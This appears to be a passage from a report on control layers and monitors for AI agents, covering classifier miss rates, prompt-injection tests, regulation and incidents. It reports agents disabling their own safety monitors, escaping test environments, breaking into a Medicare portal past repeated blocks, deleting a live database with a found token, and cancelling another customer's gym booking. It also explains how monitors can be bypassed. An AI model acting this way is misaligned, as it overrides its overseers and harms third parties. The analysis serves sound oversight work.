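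| Harmful actions missed, from 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harm through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic reports that when the testing company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with artificial cases, improvements cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Those cases were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so the miss rate in daily use may differ from both figures.

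Claude Code's auto mode did worse in a stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used 128 scenarios, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, which varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the harmful actions never reached the classifier. Anthropic's design lets some actions, including file edits inside the user's project, skip the classifier. The summary is second-hand, and another Claude model did most of the labelling, but the test suggests that a miss rate measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

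A monitor's contribution can also be hard to isolate. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the zero success rate in auto mode.

### Errors that the agent and its monitor share

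Adding a monitor helps most when it fails on different cases from the agent or other checks. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they both missed the same actions.

The dangerous actions that Anthropic's classifier missed give some reason to worry. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It interpreted the request too broadly, as the agent had. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

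Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and text planted in a document cannot reach the classifier directly. However, both are Claude models, so they may still make the same errors of judgement.

There is little direct evidence on how much protection is lost when the same model serves as both agent and monitor. Hempel and colleagues paired three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model in these roles and scored each pair by multiplying the share of harmless tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. The middle-sized model scored 93.1 out of 100 when monitoring itself, as good as with any other monitor. The smallest scored only 68.8 with itself, but it was also a poor monitor for the middle-sized model. Using the same model in both roles therefore did not consistently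 lower the score. All three models came from one family, though, so a monitor from another developer might have caught more attacks.

Fixed rules can share errors with whatever people use to check them. Yu and colleagues measured NOMOS against a separate set of rules written by hand. Both sets refused some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allowed, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. The mistake became apparent only when a stronger model read the policy and the refused requests.

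### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with impressive accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 1,998 of them.

That makes 2,093 flags, of which 95 are correct, or about 1 in 22. The general formula is:

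Share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

Catching more harmful actions barely changes the share of flags that are correct. If a monitor caught every harmful action, still only about 1 in 21 of its flags would be correct. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% instead would make about 1 in 12 correct. With Anthropic's measured error rates and the same assumed share of harmful actions, about 1 flag in 92 would be correct after the first stage and 1 in 6 after both. That improvement is the reason to add a second stage, even though adding it means missing more harmful actions.

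If each of the shop's 10,000 daily refund requests counts as one action, the monitor would flag about 209 of them. Reviewing those at four minutes each would take 14 hours, or three reviewers. The monitor would send people far fewer requests than the $200 limit, which sends them 600. But about 200 of the 209 would be legitimate, and a reviewer who has just cleared 20 honest customers may not check the next request carefully.

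False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent takes 50 harmless actions and each has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, the monitor would interrupt 64% of such tasks. If the chance were 0.4%, it would interrupt 18%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

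The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so most mistakes lead to just one retry. Wrongly blocking a refund, however, frustrates a customer.

### What a control layer cannot see

A control layer does not stop harmful actions that its permissions allow. In the banking tests, NOMOS blocked every payment to an attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the planted instruction led the agent to pay somebody else, usually a person the user had paid before, because the policy allowed payments to known recipients. With a different agent model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250 in simulated money. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a specific request, but they have not tested that rule. A layer that checks actions also cannot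 stop an agent from giving its user bad advice, because advice needs no tool call. Some attacks got past AgentCap and FORGE this way.

The written policy can also be wrong. When Yu and colleagues had a model translate policies into rules, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the tools that check a customer's identity, so no conversation could have got any further. In one trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not have worked without automatic checks for such defects. Missing rules are harder to spot because nothing visibly breaks. Of the 40 retail violations that NOMOS let through, 21 fell under two clauses that the translation had left out.

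A layer that checks only the tools an agent declares can miss actions, because the agent may write and run a script that opens a network connection directly. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such routes from FORGE's guarantee. Kairos instead runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it, adding about 1 to 2 milliseconds to each. But at that boundary a $340 refund on a particular order appears as data going to an address, so applying the shop's rules takes more guesswork. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Kairos's scores there measure how well it judges actions, not whether any can bypass the virtual machine's boundary.

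An agent with enough access can also change the automated limits themselves. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had disabled or weakened their own safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An agent should therefore have no permission to change its controls, whatever its reason. Its credentials should not let it edit the policy, silence alerts, delete logs or start software with the monitor switched off. Anthropic's classifier has rules against several of these actions, but it sometimes misses them, so withholding the permission is more reliable. A coding agent that maintains a company's systems may have a legitimate reason to change monitoring code, in which case it can propose the change and a person using a separate account can apply it.

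## What do laws and official guidance require before deployment?

Companies that withhold such permissions from their agents often do so by choice. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems, but only from December 2027, and many ordinary business agents fall outside it. Since 2011, stockbrokers in the United States have had to check orders automatically before the orders reach the market, whether or not the brokers use AI. The main official documents on agents, from Singapore's IMDA and the six cybersecurity agencies, are advisory.

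| Measure | Binding? | Systems covered | Before deployment? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for providers | High-risk AI systems | Yes | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for organisations that use the systems | High-risk AI systems | Partly; most duties apply during use | Same dates |
| US Market Access Rule | Yes, for brokers | Any system that sends orders to a securities market | Yes, and the controls must then check every order | July 2011 |
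| Six-agency guidance | No | AI agents built on language models | Yes, and during use | May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | No | AI agents | Yes, and during use | January 2026 |

### Which agents are high-risk under EU law

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, assesses loan applicants or identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery.

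X0PA's recruitment software would therefore count as high-risk, but the online shop's refund agent and a coding agent in ordinary use would not. The categories are based on harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, not on how much money a company could lose. The procurement agent in the six agencies' hypothetical example could fall outside the high-risk class even if it approved millions in fraudulent payments.

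The same AI model can be high-risk in one use and not in another. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. It advises companies to record the reasons for each system's classification, because calling something "just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis.

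The provider first decides for itself whether a system whose use is on the high-risk list poses a significant risk of harm. If it concludes that the system does not, it must document that assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and national authorities can ask to see it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI whose only function is user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. An agent that schedules work on a factory machine would not be high-risk merely because the machine is a regulated product, but one that stops the machine when a worker gets too close probably would be.

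Companies with agents outside the high-risk class still have a few duties under the Act. For example, they must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### Why the dates moved

The first high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113* of the Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

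According to the regulation, delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures made compliance harder than expected. The delay in standards particularly affects human oversight because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, legislators left its details to standards bodies.

The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of this supporting work. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan more easily for a fixed date, but they may have to comply before the standards are finished.

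### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. An employer that buys an AI recruitment agent is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.

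The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must build measures into it where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies
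- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

The first three concern understanding, and the last two give the overseer a way to act. For an agent, the last two can affect the whole workflow. A recruiter can easily override a ranking by moving a candidate from 80th place to the shortlist. But she cannot take back a rejection that the agent has already emailed, so the supplier could have the agent hold rejections until she has reviewed them.

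Stopping in a safe state also takes planning. If a recruiter halts the agent while it is moving 50 interviews to a new date, the supplier might design it to finish or undo the whole batch before stopping.

A separate rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so police and border guards could be exempt in some of the cases where a mistake would matter most.

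This is the only part of Article 14 that always requires a human in the loop. For other high-risk systems, a company could comply with a human on the loop if that suited the risk. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but do not create duties, come closer to describing a control layer. *Recital 73*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for systems to have, where appropriate, built-in constraints that they cannot override.

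Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. An authority could use the word "effectively" to demand test results, but without a standard, a provider cannot be sure what results would be enough. Knowing about a problem may not help overseers much. In the experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals who knew that an AI system could discriminate did not cancel out its bias.

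### What deployers must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out deployers' main duties, some of which apply before the system is used. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU's database, and may not use it if it isn't. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so in practice they need to choose and train these people before launch.

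The IAPP warns that many companies point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for a recruitment agent, but not whether that person knows the agent's weaknesses or has permission to switch it off.

Once the system is running, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep automatically generated logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. It must tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them.

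A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. To suspend an agent, a company needs another way to do the work. An employer whose recruiters have stopped screening applications themselves may find it difficult to switch back, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

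Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it does not specify how many cases one person may review. An employer could give a recruiter 25 seconds to review each candidate. An authority might object that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support", but the Act does not define how much is necessary.

### Does the research exemption cover agent tests?

The AI Act exempts some of the testing that companies usually do before they release agents, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

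Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have put these exclusions in dispute. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a news report.

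Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. She added that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

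The wording supports arguments both for and against the exclusion. A laboratory testing an unreleased model fits Article 2(8), and a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu extends the exclusion to research aimed at developing a product. But the agents acted on the live systems of real organisations, which could count as "testing in real-world conditions", and the exclusion does not cover such testing. That phrase most naturally means a planned trial outside the laboratory, though, and the companies had not planned for their agents to leave. A laboratory that already uses a model for its own daily work may also have put it into service, in which case Article 2(8) would no longer apply.

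Article 14 does not yet apply, so the inquiry concerns the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

For most companies, the limit on real-world testing matters more than the dispute over laboratories. An employer could not use Article 2(8) to exempt a pilot in which an agent ranks real candidates. The pilot would affect those candidates from the first day, even if the employer thinks the rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus lets providers test more kinds of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but only with sufficient safeguards.

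### What the six cybersecurity agencies advise

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners is stricter than EU law in one respect. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whereas the AI Act permits high-risk uses if the provider and deployer meet their duties. From December 2027, a bank could lawfully use an agent to assess loan applications, but doing so would go against the agencies' advice. On a strict reading, the shop's use of a refund agent would also go against that advice, because the agent handles customer records and money.

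The agencies also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent at all. A company may be able to simplify or drop a repetitive process, with less risk than automating it.

When a company uses an agent, the agencies recommend human control points throughout the workflow. People should be able to watch and interrupt the agent as it works, approve its decisions at mandatory points, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this choice could avoid review. The agencies' examples of such actions include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.

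The guidance illustrates the danger with an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and running agents where they cannot write to logs.

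These recommendations are in some tension with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because an agent that did only low-risk work would rarely need to reset a system. The approvals make most sense as a second line of defence, since the agencies want controls that prevent an agent permitted to do low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself.

The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages, with continuous evaluation to show when to expand its access and when to cut it back after failures. But they do not specify how many successful actions would justify the next stage. They acknowledge that small changes in wording can change the results of current tests, and that these tests only partly reflect real conditions. They say such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A company that follows the advice will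 therefore have to use weak evidence to decide when to expand an agent's access.

By default, an agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The agencies also want systems to keep working partially when one component fails. For example, if the shop's control layer lost its connection to the refund policy, the agent could still answer questions about deliveries while all refunds were on hold.

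They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. However, agents built on the same model may share errors.

The agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". This is close to arguing that a company needs a control system before full-scale deployment, but the document creates no legal duty. Its disclaimer describes the material as general and not to be treated as legal advice. Singapore's framework is also voluntary.

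### US advice and the Market Access Rule

Two of the six agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, belong to the US government, so the guidance is also US federal advice. The agencies advise organisations to align controls on agents with existing frameworks, including NIST's Zero Trust Architecture. Zero trust means a system checks each request for access, even one from inside the company's network. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, which the agencies list as further reading, is voluntary.

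Expectations for the financial industry are more specific. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, first covered AI agents in its annual report in December 2025. According to Deschamps Marquis in *FINRA's 2026 Report Addresses Emerging Trends and Current Practices*, FINRA warns of agents that go beyond what the user intended or disclose sensitive information, and encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents.

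Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how FINRA expects firms to monitor generative AI in general. Firms should keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people check regularly for errors and bias. FINRA's report creates no new rules, but according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI*, it indicates what FINRA will examine in 2026. A broker that ignored the report could expect questions from an examiner, but not a penalty for that alone.

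Brokers already have a binding duty that resembles a requirement for a control layer. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar market, or that give customers such access. The rule does not mention AI, but an AI agent trading through one of these brokers would be subject to the broker's controls.

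The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's system to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, exceed reasonable limits on price or size, or appear to duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control, review the whole system at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify annually that the system complies.

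### How Knight Capital lost $460 million with the rule in force

Brokers had to comply with the main parts of the rule from July 14, 2011. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The software was ordinary trading code, not AI. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

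The error began in a program that split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and routed them to different markets. An old function in the program, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were activated after that change, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

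In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

The staged rollout did not reveal the error. The exchange's programme did not start until August 1, so the earlier stages never processed the kind of order that would activate Power Peg. A stage provides evidence only if the system does real work, or a realistic test of it, during that stage.

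From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

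In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

Knight's unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Its main risk monitor showed trades only after they had happened, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The monitor also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where they came from.

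In Manheim and Homewood's terms, Knight had oversight without control. The staff also had no procedures for such an incident, and nobody had told the technology team when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. A stop button would have helped only if someone had known when to press it and had the authority to press it.

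Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed only that problem and did not check whether other systems could also send bad orders. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and he did not notice the difference.

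The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, so the case does not show that the required controls are ineffective. A simple second check of the installation, or a system that acted on the 97 emails, could have prevented the loss. But the rule had been in force for more than a year, and neither Knight's reviews nor the regulator had corrected the missing controls. The case also does not show how many similar losses the rule prevented at other brokers.

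Knight settled by agreeing to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was a far stronger deterrent.

Examiners have continued to find weak controls at other brokers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page describes firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, exclude certain types of order from the checks, or lack procedures for restoring a limit after a temporary increase. Some depend on a supplier's tools without understanding how they work, a mistake that a company buying an agent control plane could easily repeat. FINRA also describes a better practice, in which staff record why they released a suspicious order that the broker's system had held for review, and a supervisor separately checks whether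 the reasons were adequate.

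## What is the case for requiring a control layer before full-scale deployment?

Knight's software traded on a live market for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault, and it cost the firm roughly $10 million a minute. Proponents of control layers expect AI agents to cause similar losses. Their argument for a precondition rests on six premises:

1. AI agents act on live systems.
2. Their errors spread faster than people notice them.
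3. Nobody can undo some of the harm.
4. Tests before release cannot cover every situation.
5. Controls are harder to add later.
6. Somebody must be able to answer for what an agent did.

If all six premises are true, an organisation should place enforced limits between its agents and its live systems before it runs the agents at full scale. But three incidents from 2026 support some of the premises much better than others.

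### Agents act on live systems

Parwani argues that conversational safeguards may be enough for a small pilot but not for production. A company can secure a chatbot by filtering its inputs and outputs, but he says an agent that changes records needs a check between them. Older business software has to pass access checks and logging before it can do anything privileged. In his view, a company that drops those checks for an agent is trusting the model to govern itself.

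The number of companies that have reached that point is harder to establish. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that 55% of organisations are developing or deploying an "agentic AI operating model", and that 60% plan to have agents coordinate work across departments such as finance and procurement. Both figures come from IBM, which advises companies on using agents. The 55% figure also combines companies that only have a plan with those that already have agents at work, and neither figure shows how many companies have controls to match.

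The research firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This is weak support for a control layer because it is an analyst's prediction with a year still to run, and it combines poor controls with two commercial reasons. Gartner published it with a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll measured how much their organisations had invested in agents, so it cannot show why projects fail.

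### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

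The agent had run into a mismatch in its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The deletion erased the live database and its backups.

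Crane was at his computer and, Aquino reports, watched it happen. That made him a human on the loop, but nine seconds is too little time to read a command, understand it and stop it.

The agent had been given written safety rules, one of which prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and this "confession" made headlines. The confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. But the deletion itself supports Crane's conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

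Two controls were missing, least privilege and a delay before deletion. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company already offered tokens limited to a single project, but its set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane says Railway's tokens had no such limits. Either way, a token for managing web addresses could delete a database. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but no such delay applied when a program sent the same request directly.

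Whether a control layer would have helped depends on its design. The agent's command sent a request straight to Railway, so a layer that checked only a list of approved tools could have missed it. A layer that inspected commands could have held every deletion for approval. Allowing only deletions of test data would have been harder, because the command identified the volume by a code that did not show which kind of data it held. Bhadane and colleagues' design, in which a separate program holds the credentials, would have stopped the deletion if PocketOS had also kept its live tokens off the computer. Crane accepts that part of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he said, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

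A narrower token would have prevented the deletion without any control layer, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane reverse it.

### How losses grow with volume

PocketOS needed only one bad action. In a business like the online shop, small errors that repeat can do as much damage. Suppose a fault makes 5% of refunds wrong by $80 each, and nobody notices for two days. The loss is:

Loss = n × e × d × t

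The loss from a fault is n × e × d × t, where n is the number of refunds a day, e is the share that are wrong, d is the size of each error and t is the number of days before the fault stops. In a pilot with 100 refunds a day, the loss is 100 × 0.05 × $80 × 2, or $800. At 10,000 refunds a day, it is $80,000. If software stopped the refunds automatically after one hour, the larger loss would fall to about $1,700, assuming refunds arrive evenly around the clock.

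| When the refunds stop | Loss at 100 refunds a day | Loss at 10,000 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| After two days | $800 | $80,000 |
| After one hour | About $17 | About $1,700 |
| After 20 wrong refunds | $1,600 | $1,600 |

The first two rows support Parwani's distinction between pilots and production. An automatic stop would save about $780 in the pilot and $78,000 at full scale. If this fault happened once a year, a control costing $20,000 a year would pay for itself only at full scale.

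The last row complicates the premise that errors accumulate faster than people can find them. Losses grow with volume if the shop looks for faults on a fixed schedule, such as an accountant checking the totals every other day. If the shop instead stops after a fixed number of wrong refunds, the loss is the same at any volume. Twenty wrong refunds accumulate in about 58 minutes at 10,000 refunds a day and in four days at 100 a day. Faults therefore show up much sooner in a large deployment, but only software is likely to count them fast enough to stop at the limit.

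That software also has to recognise a wrong refund. The shop could compare each refund with the price the customer paid. This would catch an $80 overpayment on a $50 lamp, but not on a $340 chair if the customer had asked for only a partial refund. The shop can't rely on complaints either, because customers who receive too much may not report it.

The calculation leaves out the delays an automatic stop causes when the alarm is false. At full volume, about 417 refunds arrive every hour, and all of them would have to wait.

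### Harm that nobody can undo

Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but this could not undo the disruption to rental firms and their customers. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days, during which PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup. In the meantime, customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent a day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

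After the incident, Railway changed its system so that deletions by any route become final only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab describes the principle as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends partly on the tool's design. This weakens the case for a control layer a little, since a company can sometimes make an action reversible instead of checking it in advance, although it cannot do this for an email that a competitor has already read.

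The gym-booking assistant ran into the same problem with much less at stake. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the user was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tested the booking system, found that it could cancel other people's places and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved the user up to third. The system apparently did not check whether the person cancelling a place was entitled to do so. The agent reported what it had done, but could not put the other customer back when the user told it to.

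The gym's software lacked an authorisation check, which would have stopped the cancellation whatever the agent was trying to do, and would also have stopped a person who tried the same thing. The user's side lacked an approval checkpoint. One would probably have worked, since the user tried to reverse the change as soon as he heard about it, but only if the approval request had plainly stated that another customer would lose a place.

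The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), calls the agent's behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It recommends a human in the loop, particularly where an agent's actions may affect other people, and repeats for individuals its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Booking a gym class seems to be a low-risk task, but the risk came from what the agent could reach in the booking system, which the user could not have known in advance.

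The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers treat irreversibility as a reason in itself for stronger safeguards. Their joint statement of November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Under its recommendations, lower-risk applications may move faster, but deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards.

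Because that list uses "or", the online shop's refund agent could qualify solely because its actions are difficult to reverse. The agent falls outside the EU's high-risk category and $340 is not a dangerous sum, but the shop may be unable to recover a payment. The advisers do not prescribe a control layer, and a company could argue that a delay before each payment was an effective safeguard.

### What tests miss

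When Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the executive replied that it should have been impossible. "We have evals for this," he wrote, meaning automated tests of how a system behaves. Tests can only cover situations that somebody thought of or happened to generate. Few testers would have thought of an agent trying to fix a login problem by deleting a database, using a token meant for web addresses.

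In the third incident, the testing itself caused the harm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament. Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

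According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the model found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. The model also reportedly got past repeated access blocks on the way, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

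OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". OpenAI recorded the incident internally by August 12, almost eight weeks later, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, and the agency's security staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that errors can happen faster than the people responsible for them can respond. It also undermines any assumption that an agent can safely be left unsupervised during testing.

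OpenAI has since added one of the missing controls. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that new monitoring lets staff stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet. That might have ended the attack early, provided the monitoring detected it and someone was there to respond. The repeated blocks were an obvious warning, and a simple rule could have ended the run after the first few.

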